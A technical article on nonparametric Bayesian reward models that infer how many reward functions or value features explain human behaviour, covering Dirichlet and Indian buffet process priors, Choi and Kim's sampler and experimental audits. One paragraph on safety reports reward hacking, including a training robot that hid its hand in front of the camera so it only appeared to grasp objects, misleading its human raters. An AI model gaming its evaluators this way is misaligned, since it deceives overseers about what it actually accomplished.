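# Nonparametric Bayesian reward models that infer the number of value dimensions

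## Rewards, features and what is being counted

A nonparametric Bayesian reward model estimates what people want from what they do or choose. It also estimates how many separate reward functions, or how many components of a reward, are needed to explain the behaviour. A reward function gives every situation or option a number, higher for better. "Nonparametric" here means that the modeller treats the number of components as one more unknown, which can grow as data come in, instead of fixing it beforehand.

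These models descend from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour and a model of the environment. Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* lists early uses such as recovering taxi drivers' route preferences from GPS records, estimating patients' preferences to time liver transplants, and building simulated users to test dialogue systems. Developers of language models have since faced the same modelling question, as they train their models on rewards fitted to people's choices between answers.

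### Decisions and rewards

A Markov decision process describes an environment in which someone acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the present one. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) use an online shop as their example in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. The state includes information such as the customer's age and the contents of the cart, and the action is the product that the shop suggests next. The customer's response leads to a new state, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

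A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. The optimal policy has the highest expected discounted total reward. Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and looks for the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and looks for the reward. A free reward for every state would mean as many unknowns as there are states, so most methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

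r = Φw

Φ is a table with one row per state and one column per feature, and w is the list of weights. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of a robot that has to get past a rug in a small grid world. Three features matter: being on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If the weights are, say, −1, −3 and 10, a robot that crosses one square of rug to reach the goal earns 9 with clean wheels and 6 with muddy ones. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving to explain why the weights should be learned from an expert, since drivers trade off several aims at once and would struggle to write down the weight of each.

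### From behaviour to a posterior

People make mistakes, so the modeller needs a rule for how often someone with a given reward function picks something other than the best option. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

The sum runs over all available options c′, and β sets how reliable the person is. If three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 picks them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At β = 3 the person picks the best option with probability 0.95 and the worst with probability about 0.002, while at β = 0 the person picks at random.

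Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the maximum-entropy description of someone whose choices earn, on average, a reward within a fixed distance of the best. They also apply it to demonstrations by treating each one as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir apply the formula to each action, replacing r(c) with Q*(s, a) and multiplying the probabilities over all the expert's actions. β appears as α or η in the original papers. It is unrelated to the concentration parameter, also written α, that sets how readily a prior creates new groups or features.

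When the person compares just two options, and β is 1, the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The probability that an option with reward 1.5 is preferred to one with reward 0.5 is 0.73. It rises to 0.95 when the rewards differ by 3, and it is 0.5 when they are equal. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

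Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the model to train simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They likened the model to Elo ratings in chess. Because human raters make some errors however large the gap is, they added a 10% chance of a random answer. A gap of 3 then gives a probability of 0.91, and no gap can give more than 0.95.

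Bradley-Terry has since become the standard reward model for language models, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it canonical. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions, including that a single number determines every preference and that it doesn't matter which annotator answered, and notes that they are often violated in practice. One way to relax these two assumptions is to leave the number of reward functions or features open.

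Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so Bayesian inference assigns probabilities to reward functions instead of picking a single best one. It starts from a prior, the plausibility of each reward function before any data, multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed choices, and rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible at first, one scoring option a higher than option b by 1 and the other scoring b higher than a by 1. Each choice of a multiplies the odds in favour of the first function by 2.7, so after three such choices its probability is 0.95. With a continuum of reward functions, the rescaling constant is usually too hard to compute, and the common alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the candidates. At each step the algorithm proposes a small change and accepts it if the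 posterior goes up; if the posterior goes down, it accepts with probability equal to the ratio of new to old. The rescaling constant cancels in these ratios, and in the long run the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. When the number of groups or features is also unknown, some proposals add or remove one, and the share of samples with three groups estimates the posterior probability of three. Gershman and Blei (2011) note in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* that the walk needs many steps and that it is hard to tell when it has run long enough.

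### Three quantities under one name

"The number of dimensions" can mean the number of distinct reward functions in a population. Choi and Kim count these by sorting trajectories into groups, each with its own reward function. Their algorithm has no record of who produced which trajectory. A group need not correspond to a person, since the same person may act on different rewards in different situations. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses a separate Bradley-Terry reward for each user, so the count is the number of users.

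The number of value dimensions can also mean the number of features in one reward function, which is the number of columns of Φ. In the highway simulation that Choi and Kim used, a single driver's reward had six features, fixed by hand: one for collisions, three for the lane and two for the speed. Their later paper, *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, builds the features from data and infers how many there are.

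The number of value dimensions can also mean the rank of a table of rewards with one row per person and one column per option. The rank is the smallest number of reward patterns whose weighted sums can reproduce every row. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) takes this approach, which looks for directions of variation instead of kinds of people.

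A small table is enough to pull these apart.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Person 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The three rows are all different, so there are three reward functions. But the rank is two, because person 3's row is the sum of the other two, which are not multiples of each other. Person 3 combines the values of the other two people and adds no new value.

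The number of features the table needs depends on what counts as a feature. If a feature can take any value, two are enough, namely the rows of persons 1 and 2, which person 3 weights equally. If a feature must be either on or off, as in Choi and Kim's feature construction, reproducing the numbers exactly takes three. Two on/off features allow only four kinds of option, and an option with neither feature is worth zero to everybody, but no option in the table is. One set of three that works has a feature shared by A and D, another shared by B and C, and a third shared by B and D. Person 3's weights are then 1, 1 and −2. Other sets of features fit equally well. The rank can never exceed the number of reward functions or the number of features that people share.

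The rank computed from fitted rewards can be too high. Adding 5 to all of person 3's rewards raises the rank of the table to three without changing that person's choice probabilities. Subtracting each person's mean before computing the rank fixes this. Differences in scale affect the number of reward functions, not the rank. A fourth person with rewards (2, −2, 0, 0) would add a reward function but no dimension. This person would rank the options the same way as person 1, but would pick A over B 98% of the time instead of 88%.

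### Why infer the number

Most of this work uses one of two priors. The Dirichlet process puts each person or trajectory in one group, so it suits counting reward functions. The Indian buffet process lets each object have several features, so it suits counting features. With either prior, the modeller does not have to guess the number in advance, which helps because guessing too high or too low does harm.

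Suppose a model uses one reward function for all three people in the table, equal to their average, (⅔, −⅔, ⅔, −⅔). It then predicts that each person prefers C to D with probability 0.79, but the true probability is 0.5 for person 1 and 0.88 for persons 2 and 3. A model with two shared features that can take any value fits the table perfectly, but a model with two groups still forces at least two people with different values to share a reward function.

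Setting the number too high causes errors that are harder to notice. Person 1 is indifferent between C and D. If the data include four comparisons of the pair, chance alone splits them three to one or more unevenly in 10 cases out of 16, and a model with a spare dimension can fit that split as a preference. At three to one, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is 1.1, although the true gap is zero. Choi and Kim make the same point about solving a separate problem for each trajectory, since a single trajectory may hold too little data to determine a reward.

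The older approach is to fit models of several sizes and compare them on a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. In inverse reinforcement learning this takes a lot of computation, because testing each candidate reward requires solving a decision process. A nonparametric model covers all the sizes in one fit and returns a distribution over them. Gershman and Blei applied an Indian buffet process to the scores of 234 people on 13 reasoning tasks, and the samples suggested around four to seven underlying factors. They add that such models are not a general solution to model selection.

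The number of value dimensions also matters for safety. Reward hacking means scoring well on the learned reward while doing badly on the intended one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such failures partly to the compression of rich human values into lower-dimensional rewards, which is what a model with too few value dimensions does. Extra dimensions would not have helped in a case from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), where a robot in training to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people judging its clips could not judge depth, so the comparisons used to train the reward were themselves wrong. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

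## Choosing a prior over the number of groups or features

A model that infers the number of groups or features still starts from assumptions about that number. The Dirichlet process and the Indian buffet process each assign a prior probability to every possible count, and with a few dozen trajectories these probabilities can strongly affect the inferred count. They depend on the concentration parameter α and on the number of rows in the data, where a row is whatever the model sorts into groups or assigns features to, such as a trajectory, a person or an option.

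### The Dirichlet process

The derivation starts from a model with a fixed number of groups, K. Griffiths and Ghahramani (2005), in *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process*, give the groups' shares of the population a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of K shares that add up to one. Its parameter is α/K for every group. Averaging over all possible shares gives the probability that trajectory i joins group k:

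(m_k + α/K) / (i − 1 + α)

Here m_k is the number of earlier trajectories in the group. Now let K grow without limit. For a group that already has members, α/K vanishes. The probability of joining any particular empty group also vanishes, but there are nearly K of them, and together they keep a probability that depends on α. The result is the Chinese restaurant rule:

P(join group k) = m_k / (i − 1 + α)

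P(open a new group) = α / (i − 1 + α)

The statisticians Jim Pitman and Lester Dubins named the Chinese restaurant process after the seemingly unlimited seating of Chinese restaurants in San Francisco. Here, the customers are trajectories and the tables are groups. If α = 1 and the first three trajectories form one group of two and one group of one, the fourth joins the larger group with probability 1/2, joins the smaller with probability 1/4 and starts a new group with probability 1/4.

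The order in which trajectories arrive doesn't affect the probability of a grouping. Gershman and Blei prove this by multiplying the probabilities, which gives an expression that depends only on the number of groups and their sizes. With α = 1, the probability that trajectories 1 and 2 share a group and 3 is alone is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The probability that 1 and 3 share a group and 2 is alone is also 1/6.

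The rule only sorts trajectories into groups. Each new group draws its reward function from the base distribution, the second component of the full Dirichlet process. In Choi and Kim's model for multiple reward functions, the base distribution is the prior on reward weights, for example an independent normal distribution for each weight.

Trajectory i opens a new group with probability α/(α + i − 1), so the expected number of groups among N trajectories is the sum of these probabilities:

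E[groups] = α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + N − 1)

With α = 5 and 20 trajectories, the sum from 5/5 to 5/24 is about 8.5, with a standard deviation of 2. A modeller who picks α = 5 therefore expects eight or nine reward functions before seeing any trajectories. Gershman and Blei give the shorter formula α log N, which describes the growth for large N but gives 15 here, far too high. For small data sets, α log(1 + N/α) is a better approximation, and it gives 8.0 here.

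### The Indian buffet process

The Indian buffet process is a prior over tables of ones and zeros, with one row per object and one column per feature. Griffiths and Ghahramani again begin with K columns. Each feature has its own popularity, the probability that any given row has it, and these popularities come independently from a Beta(α/K, 1) distribution. They need not add up to one. If m_k of the first i − 1 rows have feature k, then row i has it with probability

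(m_k + α/K) / (i + α/K)

As K grows, this becomes m_k/i for every feature that some earlier row has. For an unused feature the probability is close to α/(iK), and there are nearly K unused features, so the number of new ones in row i averages α/i. A count of many independent, individually unlikely events follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the rule for the infinite table:

- Row i takes each existing feature with probability m_k/i.
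- Row i then adds a Poisson-distributed number of new features, with mean α/i.

The metaphor here is the lunch buffet at London's Indian restaurants, where each customer takes several dishes. In a sample Griffiths and Ghahramani drew with α = 10, the first customer took 17 dishes. The second took 7 of those and 3 new ones, and the third took 8 dishes that earlier customers had tried and 2 new ones.

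Adding up the new features over all rows gives the total. A sum of independent Poisson counts is itself Poisson, so the number of features in use, K₊, is Poisson with mean

E[K₊] = α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) = α·H_N

where H_N is the Nth harmonic number. With α = 1 and 128 rows the mean is 5.4, and the probability of a count between three and eight is 81%. The number of features in any single row is also Poisson, with mean α however many rows there are.

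Code that simulates a table from the first row down needs a mean of α/i new features for row i. Gershman and Blei print the mean as α/N for every row, which is correct only for the last one. An MCMC sampler can still use α/N for every row it updates, because row order doesn't matter and the sampler can treat that row as the last.

### How the counts grow

| Expected count | 20 rows | 200 rows | 2,000 rows |
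|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process, α = 1 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Indian buffet process, α = 1 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Dirichlet process, α = 5 | 8.5 | 19.1 | 30.5 |
| Indian buffet process, α = 5 | 18.0 | 29.4 | 40.9 |

The two priors give the same expected count at α = 1 because both sums reduce to the harmonic number H_N. At α = 5 the Indian buffet process gives a higher expected count, since its first row adds five features on average, while the first trajectory opens only one group. Once N is much larger than α, multiplying N by ten adds about 2.3α to either expected count.

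Under these priors, the number of groups or features keeps growing as data are added. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, defend this with the example of medical patients, whose symptoms may reflect known diseases, unknown ones and any number of genetic and environmental causes. They see no reason to suppose that any one finite list of causes is correct. Human values may well be similar. But if the data come from, say, exactly three kinds of driver, the assumption of endless growth is false, and the posterior number of groups can fail to settle on three however much data there is. Statisticians have therefore proposed other priors.

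### One label or several features

The Dirichlet process gives each row a single label, which suits cases where a person's type determines their whole reward function. It also leaves less to estimate, because 20 trajectories need only 20 labels, while a table with five features for each trajectory has 100 entries.

Griffiths and Ghahramani illustrate the alternative with a friend who is married, a Democrat and a Red Sox fan. Each fact explains some of his behaviour, and none makes the others less likely. A model that gives each person one label would need a separate group for every combination that occurs. Ten on/off features allow 1,024 combinations, and the model would have to learn each group's reward function from that group's members alone.

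For the three people in the earlier table, a Dirichlet process needs three groups, so person 3's choices don't improve the estimates for the other two. An Indian buffet process with people as rows needs only two features, and person 3's choices help to estimate both. Inference is harder, however, because the model must also infer which parts of a person's behaviour belong to which feature.

### What counts as a row

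Since both expected counts grow with N, a modeller can change the prior while keeping α fixed by changing what counts as a row. Choi and Kim use trajectories as the rows of their Dirichlet process, so each additional trajectory raises the expected number of reward functions. After M trajectories, the next one has a new reward function with prior probability α/(α + M), which is 20% for α = 5 and M = 20. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a mixture that instead groups individual observations, each a state and the action taken there, so that a simple reward function can explain each group. Twenty trajectories of 40 steps give 800 observations. Under a Dirichlet process with α = 5, the expected number of groups is 8.5 if the rows are the 20 trajectories and 25.9 if they are the 800 observations.

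In feature models, the rows are often options or tests rather than people. *A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features* (Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen, 2006) infers the features behind people's choices between pairs, and its rows are the options. With α fixed at 1, the expected number of features is 2.1 for four options and rises only when options are added, regardless of how many people make the comparisons. In Gershman and Blei's reasoning-task example, the rows are the 13 tests, which gives a prior mean of 3.2 factors at α = 1. Using the 234 participants as rows would have given 6.0.

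In Choi and Kim's feature-construction model, the rows are yes/no indicators that a designer supplies, and the columns are reward features made by joining indicators with "and". One of their test environments is a 32 × 32 grid of coloured objects, where an indicator might be "less than 3 squares from the nearest object of colour 1". Four colours and 32 distances make 128 indicators, which gives the 5.4 expected features at α = 1. With two colours, there would be 64 indicators and 4.7 expected features. Adding demonstrations doesn't change this prior, but it does add evidence that can override it.

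The choice of rows also changes what α means. In this model, α is the average number of reward features that each indicator enters. At α = 1, 128 indicators produce about 128 entries across five or six features. Each feature is then a conjunction of about 24 conditions, which would hardly ever be true. Choi and Kim's model also has an on/off switch for each indicator, with a prior that favours leaving most of them off, which shortens the conjunctions.

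A model can infer features for both the people giving ratings and the items they rate. Ghahramani and colleagues describe a film-rating model with one Indian buffet process prior for viewers' features and another for films' features, linked by a matrix of weights. The number of viewer features then grows with the number of viewers, and the number of film features grows with the number of films.

### Setting α

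For the Dirichlet process, the probability that two randomly chosen rows share a group is 1/(1 + α), which is often easier to judge than α itself. Someone who thinks two random trajectories would have the same reward function half the time should pick α = 1, while α = 5 implies a probability of one in six. For the Indian buffet process, α is the average number of features per row.

This ties two separate judgements together, since a modeller who wants many features per row also gets many features in total. Ghahramani and colleagues call the link undesirable and add a second parameter, which they write as β (no relation to the β of the Boltzmann-rational model). Row i then takes an existing feature with probability m_k/(β + i − 1) and adds new ones at an average of αβ/(β + i − 1). Each row still has α features on average, but the expected total is now

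E[K₊] = α · (β/β + β/(β + 1) + … + β/(β + N − 1))

The sum in brackets is the expected number of groups under a Dirichlet process with concentration β. With α = 10 and 100 rows, the expected total number of features is 20 at β = 0.2, 52 at β = 1 and 157 at β = 5. A smaller β suits people who share more of their values.

The other way to avoid a bad guess is to put a prior on α and infer it along with everything else. Görür and colleagues use a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, whose density is e^(−α). As a function of α, the probability of a feature table is proportional to α^K₊ · e^(−α·H_N). Multiplying the two gives another Gamma distribution:

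α | table ~ Gamma(1 + K₊, 1 + H_N)

The sampler can draw α directly from this Gamma distribution in every round. Its mean is (1 + K₊)/(1 + H_N), so α averages 1.6 when four options have four features in total and 0.78 when 128 options do. For a general Gamma(a, b) prior, a replaces the 1 in the numerator and b the 1 in the denominator. The Dirichlet process needs an extra sampling step because its probability contains a ratio of gamma functions of α, which does not combine with a Gamma prior to give another Gamma distribution.

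A hyperprior on α weakens the assumption about the count but does not remove it. With 128 rows, the expected number of features is 5.4 both under Gamma(1, 1) and with α fixed at 1, but the hyperprior raises the probability of ten or more features from 5% to 18%. Both of Choi and Kim's models take α as a fixed input, so the counts they infer may depend on the value chosen.

### The rich-get-richer effect and minority values

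Under both rules, groups and features gain new rows in proportion to the number they already have, which makes uneven divisions more probable than even ones. If 20 trajectories fall into two groups, a split of 19 and 1 has 10.5 times the prior probability of a split of 10 and 10, whatever α is. Inferring that a population is evenly divided therefore requires enough evidence to outweigh the prior.

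Small groups and rare features are common under these priors. Under the Indian buffet process, the expected number of features that exactly m rows share is α/m. With α = 1 and 100 rows, 2.9 of the 5.2 expected features belong to ten rows or fewer. Rare features also appear after fitting. Griffiths and Ghahramani tested their model on 100 small, noisy images made from four components, and the most probable number of features was around six. Four of these appeared in about 40 images each, and the others appeared in fewer than five on average. In the conference version of *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process*, they found about seven features in photographs of four household objects, and the three extra features coded for slight differences in the objects' positions. An inferred count means little without the number of rows behind each group or feature, because a rare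 one may reflect a minority's values or noise.

The effect works as a base rate for an individual with minority values. Suppose 98 of 100 people are in one group and 2 are in another, with α = 1. Before a newcomer makes any choices, the odds are 49 to 1 that they belong to the majority rather than the minority. If each choice shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7, as in the earlier example of two opposed reward functions, they must choose the minority's way four times in a row before the smaller group becomes more probable. After two such choices, the odds are still 6.6 to 1 for the majority. For someone whose values match neither group, the starting odds are 98 to 1 for the majority over a new group, and the likelihood of a new group is an average over every reward function the base distribution allows, most of which fit badly.

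These odds are reasonable if the rows are a fair sample of the people the model will serve, but misleading if the sample under-represents the minority. They are also misleading if the rows are trajectories and a few people supplied most of them, because one person with 50 recordings counts as much as 50 people with one each. The Indian buffet process has the same base rate for a rare feature, about 49 to 1 against in this example, but a mistake does less harm. A newcomer who is wrongly denied one feature can still have all the others right, while a newcomer placed in the wrong group gets that group's entire reward function.

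## Inferring an unknown number of reward functions from demonstrations

Choi and Kim's method for multiple reward functions jointly infers how to group a set of unlabelled trajectories and which reward weights each group follows. The value dimensions it counts are the distinct reward functions in the data.

### The model

The method assumes that whoever produced a trajectory kept to one reward function throughout. The data then arise in three steps:

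1. Trajectory m gets a group label c_m from the Chinese restaurant rule with concentration α.
2. Each group k draws its reward weights r_k, one per feature, from independent normal distributions.
3. The person picks every action in trajectory m by the Boltzmann-rational model, with Q* computed from the group's reward function.

Multiplying the three parts gives the posterior, up to a constant:

P(c, r | X) ∝ P(c | α) · Π_k P(r_k) · Π_m P(X_m | r_c_m)

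Here X_m is the mth trajectory and r_c_m is the reward function of its group. Splitting a group in two usually lowers the first two factors and raises the third, so a split raises the posterior only if the trajectories disagree enough.

### One sweep of the sampler

In each sweep, the sampler proposes a new group for each trajectory, one at a time, and then adjusts the reward function of every group.

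For trajectory m, it proposes a group by the Chinese restaurant rule, treating the trajectory as the last to arrive. With 20 trajectories and α = 5, it proposes a new group 5 times in 24. A new group needs a reward function, so the sampler draws one from the prior. It then accepts the move with probability

min{1, P(X_m | proposed reward) / P(X_m | current reward)}

If the log-likelihood of the trajectory is −30 under its current reward function and −32 under the proposed one, the proposal is accepted with probability e^(−2), or about 14%. The prior does not appear in this probability because the proposals are already drawn from it. Neal (2000) proposed this kind of update in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* for cases where, as with reward functions, no formula exists for averaging the likelihood over all possible group parameters.

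The second half of the sweep updates each group's weights with a Langevin step, a random step with a push uphill:

r* = r_k + (τ²/2)·∇log f(r_k) + τ·ε

f(r) is the prior density of r times the likelihood of all the group's trajectories, τ sets the step size and ε is standard normal noise. Since the push makes some moves likelier than their reverses, the acceptance probability has to correct for it:

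min{1, f(r*)·g(r*, r_k) / (f(r_k)·g(r_k, r*))}

g(x, y) is the density of proposing y from x, which is proportional to exp(−‖y − x − (τ²/2)·∇log f(x)‖² / 2τ²). Choi and Kim print x − y instead of y − x, which reverses the push, so code should not copy that line.

The gradient has a simple meaning when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Each observed step then adds this to the gradient of the log-likelihood:

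β · [μ(s, a) − Σ P(a′ | s)·μ(s, a′)]

The sum is the model's average over all available actions a′. If a driver keeps choosing actions that lead to more time in the left lane than the current weights predict, the update increases the left-lane weight.

### Why every step needs planning

A step towards a distant goal may earn no immediate reward, so the sampler evaluates it using Q*, which also counts later rewards. Computing Q* requires solving the decision process for its optimal policy. Changing one reward weight can alter Q* in every state, so the sampler must solve a new planning problem for each new candidate reward function.

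The sampler can reuse stored values of Q* when it moves a trajectory between existing groups, but it must solve a new planning problem for each new group or set of weights it proposes. With 20 trajectories, three groups and α = 5, a sweep proposes about four new groups and three new sets of weights, so 500 sweeps require solving about 3,600 planning problems. The number of states determines how much computation each problem takes.

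Computing the gradient also requires a matrix inversion. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that Q* has a gradient at almost every reward function. As long as a change in the reward does not change the optimal policy, values are linear in the reward, so the gradient stays the same. They therefore store each policy they have solved for, along with linear inequalities that describe the reward functions for which it is optimal. If a new candidate reward function satisfies these inequalities, the stored results still apply.

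The main baseline needs even more planning. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) clusters trajectories by expectation-maximisation (EM). EM alternates between computing the probability that each trajectory belongs to each of K groups and fitting each group's reward function to all the trajectories, weighted by these probabilities. The modeller supplies K, although some groups may end up empty. Every round runs a complete reward-learning procedure for each group, whereas Choi and Kim's sampler takes one step per group. On a small grid world with ten trajectories per reward function, the sampler converged in much less computing time than EM.

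### Estimating the reward behind a new trajectory

After the sampler has run on M trajectories, a new one doesn't require starting again. The Chinese restaurant rule gives the prior probability that it follows an existing group's reward function or one that nobody has shown yet. Choi and Kim represent all the unseen reward functions by a single one, r̂, which is the most probable reward function given the new trajectory alone. The estimate is then a weighted average:

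r_new ≈ (1/Z) · [α·P(X_new | r̂)·r̂ + Σ n_k·P(X_new | r_k)·r_k]

The sum runs over the groups and is averaged over the stored samples. Here n_k is the size of group k, and Z makes the weights add up to one.

This shortcut overestimates the probability that the new trajectory has a new reward function, because r̂ is close to the best fit available and a random draw from the prior usually fits much worse. Suppose α = 1 and there are three groups of three trajectories. The new trajectory has log-likelihood −10 under one group's reward function, −20 under each of the other two, and −8 under r̂. The shortcut gives a new reward function a probability of 71%. If the likelihood averaged over the whole prior were e^(−14), the correct probability would be 0.6%.

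Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show that when we are unsure which group a person belongs to, we maximise expected reward by following the optimal policy for the averaged reward. That policy can still differ from what the person would do. Choi and Kim's paper on MAP inference gives an example in which an expert always tries to move right along a chain of five states, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean led to a policy that stayed at the left end, while the most probable reward function reproduced the expert's policy.

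### Results on a grid, a highway and a video game

Choi and Kim measure success by the expected value difference, which is the true reward an agent loses by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward instead of the policy that is optimal for the true reward. A difference of zero means the learned reward is as good as the true one for choosing actions.

The first test used an 8 × 8 grid world with three random reward functions over 16 features. With only a few trajectories per reward function, grouping the trajectories was no better than learning a separate reward function from each. With more data, both grouping methods, the Dirichlet process model and EM, beat separate learning. The Dirichlet process model also did better than EM, whether EM was allowed three, six or nine groups.

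The highway test had three simulated drivers. Two tried to drive fast without collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps, and Choi and Kim repeated the test on ten data sets.

| Method | Mean number of groups | Data sets with exactly three groups | Expected value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
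| Separate reward per trajectory | – | – | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| EM, at most 3 groups | 2.2 | 3 of 10 | 4.53 ± 0.96 |
| EM, at most 6 groups | 3.1 | 7 of 10 | 0.89 ± 0.57 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform reward prior | 3.3 | 7 of 10 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| Dirichlet process, normal reward prior | 3.1 | 9 of 10 | 0.36 ± 0.05 |

The third column follows from the published means and standard errors, because only one set of whole-number counts fits each pair. EM did badly when limited to the true number of groups, because it often merged two drivers and could not separate them again. With a limit of six, it left the spare groups mostly empty and reached the same average count as the better Dirichlet process model. Its expected value difference was higher, but the gap is smaller than its standard error. A generous upper limit therefore achieved much of what the nonparametric prior did here.

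The main text also gives no value of α for these runs, so readers cannot separate the influence of the prior on the counts from that of the data. For nine trajectories, the prior mean is 2.8 groups at α = 1 and 5.5 at α = 5. A result of 3.1 groups is impressive if α was 5, but much less so if it was 1.

The third test used the game *Mario Bros*, with four players who each supplied three trajectories. The expert player collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided enemies, the enemy killer avoided coins, and the fourth player avoided both and ran for the finish. Choi and Kim had a simulator but no table of transition probabilities, so they learned the rewards with a method that doesn't need one. Their model found five groups. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's, and it split the enemy killer's three trajectories into a group of two and a group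 of one.

Choi and Kim count one mistake, the misplaced trajectory. The adjusted Rand index also penalises the split, because it looks at pairs of trajectories:

ARI = (A − E) / ((T + G)/2 − E)

T is the number of pairs that truly belong together, G is the number that the model groups together, and A is the number counted in both. E = T·G/(number of all pairs) is the value of A expected by chance. The index is 1 for a perfect grouping and averages 0 for a random one. Putting everything into one group also scores 0. In the *Mario* test there are 66 pairs, with T = 12, G = 11 and A = 8, so E = 2 and the index is 6/9.5, or 0.63. EM found three groups whether its limit was four or eight, and scored 0.33 both times, even though Choi and Kim restarted it 100 times.

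The model inferred two groups, each with its own reward function, for the enemy killer, which was designed as one style of play. The learned weights show why the extra group matters little. Both groups have a weight of 1.00 on killing enemies, and their weights on coins are −1.00 and −0.42. When Choi and Kim had the computer play with each reward function, it collected nearly the same number of coins, 7.55 and 7.85 per level, and killed 2.8 and 1.9 enemies.

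### Auditing a recent run

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) rebuilt the method and reported enough detail to check the run step by step. The experiment used ObjectWorld, a 10 × 10 grid with coloured objects, and 16 on/off features for the colours of the nearest and second-nearest object. One expert liked red and disliked blue, and the other had the opposite tastes. Each produced ten trajectories of 20 steps. Katupilla and Lakshminath set α = 5, which gives a prior mean of 8.5 groups. They ran the sampler for 500 sweeps and discarded the first 100.

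The run ended with two groups and an adjusted Rand index of 1.000, and the data had clearly outweighed the prior. But the chain settled on two groups only at around sweep 250, so about 150 of the 400 retained sweeps come from before that point. Posterior probabilities computed from all 400 would mix sweeps from before and after the chain settled.

Shorter runs gave other answers:

| α | Groups after 300 sweeps | Adjusted Rand index |
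|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.547 |

A score of 0.458 would result, for instance, if one group held all ten of one expert's trajectories and two of the other's, and the remaining eight were split into groups of five and three. Katupilla and Lakshminath infer that the chain needs more than 300 sweeps to leave this arrangement. That is hard to reconcile with the main run, which had settled by sweep 250 at the same α. A separate run of only 100 sweeps scored 0.800, which corresponds to one misplaced trajectory out of 20. The simplest explanation is that results vary a lot between runs. The identical scores for the first three values of α are weak evidence that α doesn't matter, because all five runs started from the same random seed.

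The recovered rewards look much worse than the grouping. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled every weight vector to length one and measured the distance from each true vector to the nearest recovered one, which averaged 1.355. For vectors of length one,

distance² = 2 − 2·cos θ

so the cosine of the angle between them is about 1 − 1.355²/2 = 0.08. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two recovered vectors pointing in random directions would average a distance of about 1.30, slightly better than the fitted ones. The single reward function of their maximum-entropy baseline had an error of 1.194. The low cosine also conflicts with the paper's plot of the weights, which it describes as accurate for red and blue and near zero for everything else. Weights like those would have a cosine close to 1.

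Some of the error may be harmless. The default grid contains no blue objects, so the trajectories carry no information about the blue weight. A wrong weight wouldn't change behaviour on that grid, but it could on one with blue objects. Katupilla and Lakshminath don't report the expected value difference, which would show how much the errors affect behaviour. Their error measure also favours runs that find too many groups, because each true vector is then more likely to have a recovered vector near it. This may be why the error was lower, 1.054, in the 300-sweep run that found three groups.

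In a second experiment, Katupilla and Lakshminath added a third expert, who liked black and disliked green. The adjusted Rand index was 0.58, and trying α = 8, 10 and 15 did not improve it. The grid had no blue objects, so the second expert only avoided red, and most of the third expert's behavior was compatible with that. They then searched 20 random grids, found one with red, blue and black objects, and got an index of 0.48.

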